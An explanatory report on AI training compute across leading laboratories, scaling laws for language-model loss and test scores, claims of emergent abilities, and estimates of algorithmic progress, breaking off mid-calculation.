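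The estimate for Meta has the same weakness. Meta had about 1.7 million H100e running, and Epoch assigns 52 percent of that compute to Meta's laboratory, with an interval from 33 to 81 percent. The estimate relies mainly on SemiAnalysis's model and some offhand remarks by analysts on a podcast.

Epoch is more confident in its estimate for SpaceXAI because SpaceX has published chip counts for its two Colossus sites in Memphis. The sites held about 554,000 H100e at the end of 2025, and the laboratory probably had another 60,000 or so elsewhere. The estimate of Anthropic's data-centre power comes from OpenAI's memo to investors, but the chip count at one large site supports the result. Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips, or 470,000 H100e, and Anthropic was its main or only user. Anthropic also rented many Nvidia chips and TPUs.

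Epoch says that Anthropic almost certainly had much less compute than OpenAI, even though the ranges it estimates for the two overlap. One reason is that OpenAI had raised about 50 percent more money. Epoch's definitions also slightly favour Anthropic. Cloud companies run both laboratories' models for their own customers, and Epoch includes that compute in Anthropic's total because Anthropic pays for it, but leaves it out of OpenAI's because OpenAI didn't. It makes up roughly a tenth of Anthropic's total. Including the compute Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models could have raised OpenAI's total by up to a quarter.

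The fleets have changed a good deal since then. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month. Colossus 1 alone moved about 280,000 H100e of existing capacity from one laboratory to another. Epoch thinks about 1.1 million of SpaceX's roughly 1.4 million H100e remained for SpaceXAI in mid-2026. Anthropic planned to spend around $6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026, nearly as much as in all of 2025. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion over the year, three times as much as in 2025.

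### Research, final training runs and inference

The best evidence on how an AI lab divides its compute comes from OpenAI's spending. In 2024, OpenAI spent $6.8 billion on compute, with about $5 billion going to research and the rest, a little over a quarter, to inference. Its compute spending more than doubled in 2025, and Epoch AI finds that OpenAI split it roughly evenly between research and inference.

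If each year's split between research and serving users also held at the end of that year, OpenAI's research fleet still grew from about 280,000 H100e to about 870,000 during 2025. Its fleet serving users grew almost ninefold, from about 100,000 H100e to roughly the size of the research fleet. Anthropic shifted less toward serving users and still spent most of its compute budget on research and training in 2025.

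Final training runs take a small part of the research budget. *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* summarises media reports on OpenAI's 2024 spending, which indicate that more than half of the company's compute went to experiments and other research. Inference took about a quarter, so final training runs took at most another quarter. Epoch sees the same pattern at other laboratories.

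The size of the fleets makes this plausible. At 40 percent utilisation, OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could have done the 5e26 FLOP behind Grok 4, the largest known training run, in a little over eight days:

5e26 FLOP ÷ (1.74 million × 1e15 FLOP/s × 0.40) ≈ 720,000 seconds

The size of a laboratory's chip fleet is a poor guide to the size of its largest model, because the laboratory chooses how to divide its chips among training, experiments and users. OpenAI could have trained a much bigger model by moving chips from experiments or users, and a laboratory with a smaller fleet could match OpenAI's largest run by giving its own a larger share. No laboratory would stop all its other work to train one model, though, and chips spread over many sites can't easily be used together.

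### What the other chips do

If 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025, about 10 million were outside the five laboratories. Epoch doesn't fully break down this remainder, but its estimates account for some of it. Google had about 1.8 million H100e beyond DeepMind's share, for cloud customers and products such as advertising, search and translation. Anthropic is one of those customers, so its total already includes some of this compute.

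Meta used about 0.8 million H100e for its core business, mainly recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements each user sees. These systems are now large models built on the same transformer design as chatbots. The time people spent watching videos on Instagram rose 30 percent in a year, and Meta credits its recommendations with much of that rise. Meta earns more than $200 billion a year from advertising, so even a small improvement in recommendations can pay for many chips.

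Chinese companies account for roughly another 0.8 million H100e, and Microsoft's service for OpenAI's models accounts for at most 0.4 million. That leaves about 6 million H100e, more than a third of the running stock, with no clear user. Epoch AI suggests that some of it goes to smaller developers of language models and to companies that run open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Image and video generation, biology and robotics also use some. Microsoft and Amazon develop large models too, but Epoch doesn't know how much compute they use for this.

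The leading laboratories can't simply take over this compute, because other customers have already reserved much of it under long-term cloud contracts. The price of a GPU-hour rose about 30 percent in the first months of 2026, and Epoch thinks demand from OpenAI and Anthropic was the most likely cause.

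## Does more training compute make a more capable model?

More training compute makes a language model better at predicting text, and researchers can forecast the size of that improvement well. Scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding also tend to rise with compute, but less regularly. A forecast for a single test can be badly wrong even when the forecast for text prediction is right.

### What loss measures

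A language model predicts each token by assigning a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss on that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, one half gives 0.69, and one tenth gives 2.3. The average over many tokens is the model's loss, also known as cross-entropy. A loss of 2 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens.

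Loss can never reach zero on ordinary text, because no model can predict with certainty which name a stranger will write after "my sister is called". Loss also depends on the text and the tokenizer, so two models' losses are comparable only if they are measured on the same text with the same tokenizer.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from a model's size, data and compute. Kaplan and colleagues, working mainly at OpenAI, fitted the best-known early ones in 2020. They trained transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. Loss followed a power law in parameters, data and compute, as long as neither of the other two was limiting the model's performance. In a power law, multiplying the input by a given factor always changes the output by the same proportion. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplied the loss by 0.89, across eight orders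 of magnitude. The model's shape hardly mattered, since varying the ratio of width to depth 40-fold changed the loss by only a few percent. This is one reason that a single figure for compute is so informative about a model.

### Bigger models or more data?

Training compute is about 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A laboratory with a fixed compute budget can therefore train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot of text. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most extra compute should go into making the model larger, with parameters growing as compute to the power 0.73 and tokens only to the power 0.27. Developers largely followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both were trained on 300 billion tokens.

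Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reached a different answer after more than 400 training runs on models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They found that parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate. A developer with ten times the compute should therefore train a model about 3.2 times larger on about 3.2 times as much text.

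Hoffmann and colleagues trace part of their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Engineers lower it during a run on a preset schedule. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every model, so when they measured a model's loss partway through a run, its parameters were still changing in large steps. A model whose schedule ended at that point would have had a lower loss. Short runs therefore looked less effective than they were, which contributed to the advice to favour model size over training data. Many of the models in Kaplan's 2020 study also had fewer than 100 million parameters, and the trend bends slightly at larger sizes.

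Hoffmann and colleagues tested their result by training Chinchilla, which used the same compute as Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and Gopher scored 60.0 percent. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four. On 62 tasks from another collection, BIG-bench, Chinchilla averaged 65.1 percent and Gopher 54.4 percent.

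The resulting rule of thumb is about 20 training tokens per parameter. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, this ratio is best only for minimising loss with a fixed training budget. A company that expects many users may prefer a smaller model trained on far more text, because each token then costs less to serve. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on almost 39 tokens per parameter.

### The formula and its correction

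Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their runs in one equation for the loss L:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with a model of unlimited size and unlimited data, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. These two terms make up the reducible loss, the part that more compute can remove.

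Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce this fit. They lacked the original data, so they recovered 240 of the runs from the positions and colours of the points in a published graph. Their best fit has rather different constants:

| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
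| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.348 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.366 |

Two mistakes explain most of the difference. The 2022 paper rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13 percent for a training set of 100 billion tokens. The fitting program also averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up. The result was so small that the program stopped before it had found the best constants, as one of the paper's lead authors later confirmed. The early stop also made the error ranges implausibly narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that ranges that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

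The correction supports the 2022 paper's famous advice. The original equation implied about 70 training tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, which contradicted the paper's two other methods and the way Chinchilla itself was trained. The refitted equation gives about 20. The new constants are still uncertain, especially B, and the losses read from colours are accurate only to about 0.01.

### What ten times the compute buys

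Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, makes a convenient example. With the constants as printed in 2022, its reducible loss is:

406.4/(70 billion)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 trillion)^0.28 ≈ 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 0.25

Ten times the compute, split evenly, multiplies both parameters and tokens by the square root of ten. The two terms fall to 0.056 and 0.118, so the reducible loss drops from about 0.25 to about 0.17. With the corrected constants it drops from 0.16 to 0.10. Further steps look like this:

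| Compute | Parameters | Tokens | Reducible loss, 2022 constants | Reducible loss, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1x | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.25 | 0.157 |
| 10x | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.17 | 0.104 |
| 100x | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.12 | 0.069 |
| 1,000x | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 0.09 | 0.046 |

The two fits give nearly the same total loss for Chinchilla, 1.94 and 1.97, but different estimates of how much of it compute could ever remove. The lower rows are also extrapolations, since the largest model in the fit had 16 billion parameters.

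The last column shows the diminishing returns of a power law. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the remaining reducible loss, so the first removes 0.053, the second 0.035 and the third 0.023, while each takes ten times as much compute as the one before. Halving the reducible loss takes about 50 times the compute, which is roughly two and a half years of growth if the largest runs grow 5x a year.

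The balance between model size and training data also matters. With the corrected constants, Gopher's reducible loss is 0.18 and Chinchilla's is 0.16. Gopher would have needed about 2.3 times the compute to match Chinchilla without changing its ratio of tokens to parameters.

These gains look tiny when measured by total loss. The first tenfold step lowers Chinchilla's loss from 1.97 to 1.92, a fall of less than 3 percent. But loss is an average over all tokens, so it can hide a large change on a few of them. Most words in a detective story are either easy or impossible to guess, whatever the model's ability, and only a handful depend on working out who the murderer is. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) treat the conversion from compute to capability as an open question. If each equal step in capability requires multiplying compute by the same factor, exponential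 growth in compute gives only steady progress. If capability grows in proportion to compute, progress is exponential, and they think anything between the two is possible.

### Predicting test scores

Chinchilla reached a lower loss than Gopher with no more compute and beat it on most tests, which is good evidence that a lower loss brings more ability. Several studies also find that models of different sizes tend to get similar scores if they reach the same loss. It is harder to forecast what score a given amount of compute will produce.

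In an early success, OpenAI forecast GPT-4's average performance on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from models trained with a thousandth as much compute. But on individual problems, a larger model sometimes did worse than a smaller one.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, made a more systematic attempt at Apple. The usual procedure predicts loss from compute and then the score from the loss, which lets errors build up over two steps. They went directly from compute C to accuracy Q, the share of answers that are right:

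−log Q = A/C^α

For multiple-choice tests, they first adjusted Q so that guessing scores zero. They fitted the curve to runs of up to 6e21 FLOP and then predicted the scores of runs up to 6.7 times larger. The average error across twelve benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points. Errors on individual benchmarks ranged from 0.5 points on SciQ (science questions) to 5.6 on GSM8K (school maths problems).

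These errors are small, but the test was fairly easy. Every model used the same design, and the fit left out runs that scored within five points of guessing, so it couldn't show when a model would first start to succeed at a task. A factor of 6.7 is also little more than a year of growth at the frontier. The largest of these runs used about 4e22 FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4.

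Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found only 18 (39 percent) where scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, scores jumped suddenly, fluctuated, showed no trend or got worse. The pattern could also change with the experimental set-up. CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, gave a smooth curve in one group's experiments and an irregular one in another's. Measuring loss on computer code instead of web pages could reverse which of two training datasets looked better.

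Some trends may be missing only because the models tested were too similar. Lourie and colleagues show that BoolQ scores had no visible trend in one set of models because the models' losses were too close together, and that a trend appeared over a wider range of losses. The choice of tasks probably explains more of the disagreement. Apple's researchers picked twelve popular benchmarks, while the 46 tasks include many on which small models learn little.

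*Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?*, a forum post about 2022-era models, gives an extreme version of the pessimistic case. Google's PaLM came in versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. A task's improvement from the first to the second accounted for 4 percent of the variation in its improvement from the second to the third. This figure overstates how unpredictable progress is, because the middle model's score is added when calculating the first improvement and subtracted when calculating the second. If that model does well on a task by luck, the first improvement looks too large and the second too small, which makes any real relationship between them harder to see.

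*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a further difficulty with multiple-choice tests, drawing on work by Schaeffer and colleagues. Accuracy depends only on which answer the model ranks first, so a model can become steadily more confident in the right answer without scoring higher until it ranks that answer above all the wrong ones.

### Comparing models from different developers

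All these forecasts become harder when the models come from different developers. Owen (2024) fitted S-shaped curves of score against training compute to public models from several families, each a set of models that one developer trained in the same way at different sizes. But families differ in how much ability they get from each FLOP. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, tried to get around this by first measuring ability from standard test scores. Across 77 models from 21 families, a single general factor explained nearly 80 percent of the variation in scores. Within a family, this factor rose linearly with the logarithm of compute.

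They then fitted curves on weaker models and used the general factor, together with two smaller ones, to predict how stronger models would do on harder tasks. The errors were much smaller than with training FLOP as the predictor. Using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, the method forecast GPT-4's scores on tasks that involve many steps of action, though that test held out just one or two models. Ruan and colleagues also published their curves before newer models such as Llama 3.1 405B came out, and the predictions for those models held up. The method's drawback is that it needs test scores, so someone has to train at least the smaller models in a new family before it can predict the family's performance.

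*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses results from thousands of open models to estimate the score that 98 percent of models trained with a given amount of compute fall below. At 1e24 FLOP, that score is 83 percent on a test of following instructions, 54 percent on hard competition maths and 42 percent on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

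They fitted the ceiling to one period's models, aiming for 98 percent of them to fall below it, and checked it against the next period's. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the ceiling was within 2 percentage points of that target. This is a loose test, because the share above the ceiling could double from 2 to 4 percent and still pass. Most of the periods lasted only three months, and the check covered only amounts of compute that both periods had in common. Across all six benchmarks, the average error was 2.2 points, against 3.6 for a ceiling that ignored compute. In maths the ceiling kept rising, so newer models got higher scores from the same compute, presumably because training methods had improved.

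Together, these studies justify a fairly confident forecast of the average score of the next model in a family, but a much less confident forecast for a particular task or for another developer's model.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Forecasts that assume smooth improvement would fail for any ability that is absent in small models and appears abruptly in large ones. Wei and colleagues (2022) called such abilities emergent. They pointed to tasks, including arithmetic and unscrambling words, on which models scored no better than chance until they reached a certain scale and then improved sharply. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that nobody could foresee these abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

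Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score the tests. Suppose that an answer is ten tokens long and earns credit only if every token is right. If the chance of getting each token right is independent of the others, the chance of a perfect answer is that number to the power of ten:

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of a perfect answer |
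|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

The left-hand column improves steadily, while the right-hand column stays near zero and then rises sharply. The jump disappears when answers get partial credit, so on this view the sudden improvement is a "mirage".

Du and colleagues disputed this. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their finding that performance on some tasks stays at chance until a model's loss falls below a threshold, even when the measure is continuous. They propose calling an ability emergent if models with lower loss have it and models with higher loss do not. Lourie and colleagues also cite later work in which some breakthroughs still appeared under a different measure.

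Ruan and colleagues add that the early graphs had very few points. With five models spread over many orders of magnitude, a steep but smooth curve looks like a jump. They plotted dozens of models on four of the tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, including three-digit subtraction, and the scores followed smooth S-shaped curves. They could often use models that scored only slightly above chance to predict where the curve would steepen.

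Schaeffer and colleagues seem right about many of the original examples, but the jumps still matter. A sum with nine correct digits out of ten is wrong, and a program with one faulty line may not run, so for a user the ability does arrive quickly. A forecaster can predict it only by finding a measure that improves earlier, which requires someone to have thought of testing for the ability. The loss threshold is of limited help because researchers learn where it lies only after a model has crossed it.

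### Why GPT-4.5 disappointed

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it used about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, but many users were disappointed with the improvement. The case is often cited as evidence that larger training runs no longer produce worthwhile gains in capability, but there are several competing explanations.

The simplest explanation for the disappointment with GPT-4.5 is that the model improved about as much as scaling laws predict, but people expected more. It used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4, and a tenfold increase cuts the reducible loss by about a third. Users who expected another improvement like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 were comparing it with an increase of almost 70 times. On a logarithmic scale, the step to GPT-4.5 was only a little over half as large.

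A different explanation is the shift towards post-training, which was already under way. Most of GPT-4.5's compute still went into pre-training, and OpenAI's reasoning models, which had received much more reinforcement learning, were better at maths. Zhang and colleagues' data fit this explanation. Models fresh from pre-training score close to the ceiling for their compute on tests of knowledge, but well below it on maths and following instructions. A larger pre-training run with little new post-training would therefore add to a model's knowledge but leave much of its potential in maths unused.

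More pessimistic observers suspect that pre-training is nearing its limits, perhaps because good text is scarce. The corrected formula suggests that a shortage of text would have had a limited effect at this stage. If Chinchilla's developers had ten times the compute but no new text, and used all the extra compute to add parameters, the reducible loss would fall to 0.11, compared with 0.10 if they had enough new text. The shortage would matter more after another tenfold increase in compute, when the loss would be 0.09 instead of 0.07. GPT-4's size and data are not public, so this is only a rough guide to GPT-4.5. Comparing GPT-4.5's final loss with OpenAI's forecast would be a more direct test, but OpenAI does not appear to have published either number.

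Modest expected gains and the shift to post-training can explain the disappointment even if the scaling laws still hold. OpenAI could hardly have replaced GPT-4.5 with GPT-5, which probably had a smaller training run, if pre-training had been the only way to improve. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also finds that a growing share of progress comes from post-training, though more pre-training compute still makes models better.

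## How much progress comes from better algorithms instead of more compute?

Better algorithms and better data let developers reach the same capability with several times less training compute every year. Published estimates for language models range from about 3x to 60x a year, partly because analysts measure different things. On the middle estimates, these improvements account for roughly half of frontier progress, but some of that half may depend on growing compute.

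### Effective compute

In 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, an open model that took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but scores far higher on MMLU. From a comparison like this, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* infers that the compute needed to reach a given score fell by a factor of 2 to 5 each year. Researchers usually call this algorithmic progress, although it also includes better training data.

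Effective compute combines both sources of progress in one number:

Effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain since a reference year

Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 5 times as much compute as last year's, and its new methods need only a third of the compute for the same result. With last year's methods, it would have needed 5 × 3 = 15 times last year's compute to match the new model. If both rates continue, effective compute grows 225-fold in two years, 25-fold from more compute and 9-fold from better algorithms. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for 41 percent of that growth.

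In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) multiply 4.5x from compute by 3x from algorithms to get growth of more than 10x a year. They then multiply by another 3x for post-training, which brings the total above 30x. The post-training figure is an informal estimate from Anthropic, which gave no reasoning for it. Genewein and colleagues do a similar calculation for the world's hardware instead of the largest training run. They multiply 1.5x for better chips, 2.5x for investment and 3x for algorithms to get about 11x a year, but warn that the uncertainties also multiply.

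Analysts have to infer the efficiency gain from the models that developers have trained. They can't observe effective compute directly, because nobody trains last year's kind of model with 15 times the compute to see how well it performs.

### Estimates from past models

An early method was to fix a level of performance and measure how little compute later models needed to reach it. In 2020, Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet's 2012 performance had fallen 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7x a year. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that the result depends on the level chosen. Old designs can reach an easy target with only a little more compute than new ones, so better algorithms seem to matter little. But old designs might need an almost unlimited amount to reach a hard target, which would make algorithms seem to explain nearly all the progress.

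The most cited estimate for language models comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They took Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for loss, let each parameter and training token count for more every year at constant rates of growth, and fitted those rates to the results of real models. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the fit to 231 models from 2012 to 2023 showed that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7x efficiency gain per year, which most writers round to 3x.

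This method assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given time. In Epoch AI's article, Anson Ho, the study's first author, now calls that assumption clearly false. Parker Whitfill argued that it could make the estimate far too high or too low, a critique Ho describes as potentially devastating. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that developers can differ by a factor of up to 61 in the compute they need for the same capability. It attributes most progress at the frontier to compute, which grew almost 5,000-fold over the period it covers. The algorithmic improvements that all developers shared added a factor of only 7.5, about a fifth of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale.

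### Putting benchmarks on one scale

Comparing models over many years requires a test that works for both old and new models, but most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two because early models score near zero and later ones get nearly everything right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) solved this by combining many benchmarks into a single scale. Epoch AI uses the same method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which it updates with new results and reports in different units from the paper's.

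The method gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and relates them by one equation:

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 percent. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73 percent and a model two units above it scores 88 percent. The slope is steeper when a benchmark's questions are more similar in difficulty.

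Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared through a third model. If the third model shares an easy benchmark with an old model and a hard benchmark with a new one, its two scores show how much harder the second benchmark is. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and kept only models with at least four scores. They then fitted the model capabilities and the benchmark difficulties and slopes that together came closest to reproducing all the scores.

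The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1. The fit uses neither release dates nor training compute, so any trend over time or with compute comes from the test scores.

On this scale the first GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The best models gained 0.55 units a year (95 percent interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The rate stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 in 95 percent of trials that randomly left out some of the benchmarks.

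A single capability score can't show which tasks a model is good at. Claude models do better than their score predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on a test that uses images. The scale also probably overstates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have scored well on them yet.

Ho and colleagues also looked for a change in how fast capability was rising. Two straight lines fit the data best if they meet in April 2024, with capability rising 0.35 units a year before then and 0.69 after. This is weak evidence of an acceleration, because they also found one 38 percent of the time when they ran the same procedure on simulated data that contained none.

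### From capability to algorithms

To separate algorithms from compute, Ho and colleagues assume that capability C rises with the natural logarithm of training compute F:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k is the gain from more compute with the same methods, and b is the quality of the methods. The estimates of k come from single model families, where the methods stay the same. Only Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 had enough data, with four models each, and their average k was 0.168. Ten times the compute therefore adds about 0.39 units.

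With k fixed, they could calculate b for every model with a known training compute. Among the best models of their time it rose by 0.297 a year. Extra compute could have produced the same rise if it had grown by:

e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6x a year

Better methods would then supply 0.3 of the 0.55 units that the best models gain each year, or a little more than half. But the estimate depends heavily on which family supplies k:

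| Model family | k | Yearly rise in b | Algorithmic progress per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5x | 2x to 10x |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4x | 1x to 10x |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20x | 7x to 50x |

Extra compute improved the Llama 3.1 models less, so the calculation attributes more of the general improvement to algorithms. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of this family's result but found no good reason to exclude it. When they estimated k from all models together, the rate fell to 2.7x. This estimate is biased downwards because larger models also tend to be newer and have better algorithms, which makes compute look more effective than it is.

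Another way to estimate algorithmic progress, without using an equation, is to find models of similar capability that used less and less training compute over time. Researchers who used this method called it "quite unreliable". Their estimates of the reduction in compute ranged from 2x to 400x a year, depending on the level of capability, with a median of about 10x. Comparing just two models can give implausible rates. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold saving were repeated every month, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 244 million (5^12) in a year.

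### Catching up with earlier models

The highest estimate uses a method much like the one Ho and colleagues distrust. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) combines Epoch AI's compute estimates with scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of a series of scores, it finds the models that reached that score with less compute than any earlier model, and fits a line through their compute over time. The median rate of decline in the compute needed is 16x a year for 2023 to 2025. The average, weighted by how much the author trusts each line, is 57x.

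The individual lines range from 2x to about 30,000x a year. The steepest starts with xAI's Grok 3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached a similar level with far less compute about a week later, too soon for any real improvement in algorithms. A critic in the comments suspected that most of the high result came from Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which used a lot of compute for their ability. MIRI's author repeated the analysis without them and got 16x and 44x, and the critic withdrew the claim.

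Other remaining objections are that developers may tune newer models to the benchmarks, and that reasoning models save training compute partly by using more compute to answer each question. But the two sides were closer than the headline suggests. The author predicted that the compute needed to reach one particular score would fall 20-fold over the following year, and the critic predicted about 13-fold.

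The size of MIRI's estimate also reflects its focus on catch-up progress, meaning how quickly others can match a capability after someone has reached it. Later developers have help that the first one lacked, such as distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT kept 97 percent of the ability of the language model BERT with 3 percent of the training compute, a gain of more than 30x. But it needed BERT to exist first, so the same method couldn't have produced a model better than any before it. Catch-up rates are therefore useful for judging how fast abilities spread to smaller developers, but they are a poor guide to how fast the most capable models improve.

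The main estimates differ in what they cover:

| Source | What it covers | Central estimate per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 | 3x | 1.5x to 64x (95%, recalculated later) |
| Ho and colleagues | The most capable models, mostly pre-training | 6x | 1x to 50x (95%, across families) |
| Epoch AI | Ho's overall judgement, including post-training | 10x | 2x to 50x (80%) |
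| MIRI | Its author's overall judgement of catch-up progress | 20x | 2x to 200x (80%) |

If training compute grows 5x a year, algorithmic progress of 3x a year would account for 41 percent of the growth in effective compute, and 10x would account for 59 percent. Within this range, either compute or algorithms could be the larger cause.

### Why small models gain less

If algorithms became 10x as efficient each year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Epoch AI finds that hard to reconcile with how similar the two designs are. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the innovations behind the gain of about 22,000x between 2012 and 2023 that the 2024 study of language models implied.

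They began with a small modern transformer, undid one improvement at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than 2x, and their gains overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the switch from the older LSTM design to transformers, gives 21.7x, but a model with all of them was only 7.9x as efficient as an LSTM. Adding published estimates for better data, better tokenizers and mixture-of-experts designs raises the total to about 76x, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

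Gundlach and colleagues then trained each design at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. A transformer without the improvements made since 2017 needed more compute than a modern one to reach the same loss, by about the same factor at every size. The LSTM fell further behind as the target loss got lower, needing 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. If the trend continues to 1.3e22 FLOP, a typical amount for a notable model in 2023, switching from LSTMs to early transformers would cut the compute needed by a factor of 352.

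A second gain that depends on scale came when developers switched from Kaplan and colleagues' balance of model size and data to Hoffmann and colleagues'. It is worth 3.7x at the same compute. All the improvements whose value doesn't depend on scale add 2.6x:

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400x

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of this gain on a logarithmic scale. But at 1e16 FLOP, the whole gain could be only about 20x. Developers with small budgets have therefore seen far less algorithmic progress than those with large budgets, even though both could use the same published methods.

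The evidence for the large factors is limited. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM runs used less than 1e17 FLOP, so the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. Researchers have also spent years learning to scale transformers but very little time on LSTMs, which might do better with the same effort. The two changes still account for most of the gain if the difference in slope is 25 percent larger or smaller than measured. But the total is 6.5 times smaller than 22,000x, and better data and other improvements that Gundlach and colleagues didn't test may explain the rest.

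### How much is better data?

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that most of the measured algorithmic progress comes from better training data, as developers moved from raw web pages to filtered and synthetic text. He also sees signs that algorithms themselves have begun to contribute more, for example through reinforcement learning.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took a public training recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 1e19 FLOP, switching from the oldest data to the newest improved scores as much as using 12.0x the compute, and switching from the oldest recipe to the newest improved them as much as using 3.7x. Changing both was equivalent to about 15x the compute over six years,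 or 1.57x a year, well below the 44x that multiplying the two factors would give.

This is only half the usual 3x, and the experiment's small scale may be one reason. Patel and Han expect careful filtering of training text to matter less for large models, which have room to learn from poor text as well as good. Changes to the model may matter more at large scale, because many of them keep big training runs from breaking down, which makes it possible to use more compute. Measuring the compute saved at a fixed small scale misses that benefit. The experiment also leaves out synthetic data, post-training and new sources of text.

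### What happens if compute growth slows

Multiplying 5x by 3x assumes that algorithms would keep improving at 3x whatever happened to compute, which is wrong if the gains depend on scale. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows every time developers use more compute, even if nobody invents anything. Gundlach and colleagues show how misleading this can be with a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models. The models' efficiency gain grows 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs but stays at 2x when measured against ordinary transformers.

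A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that all of the 3x comes from scale, so that the efficiency gain is a fixed power of compute. Growth of 5x in compute brings a gain of 3x, which makes the power ln 3 ÷ ln 5, or 0.68. Effective compute would then grow as follows:

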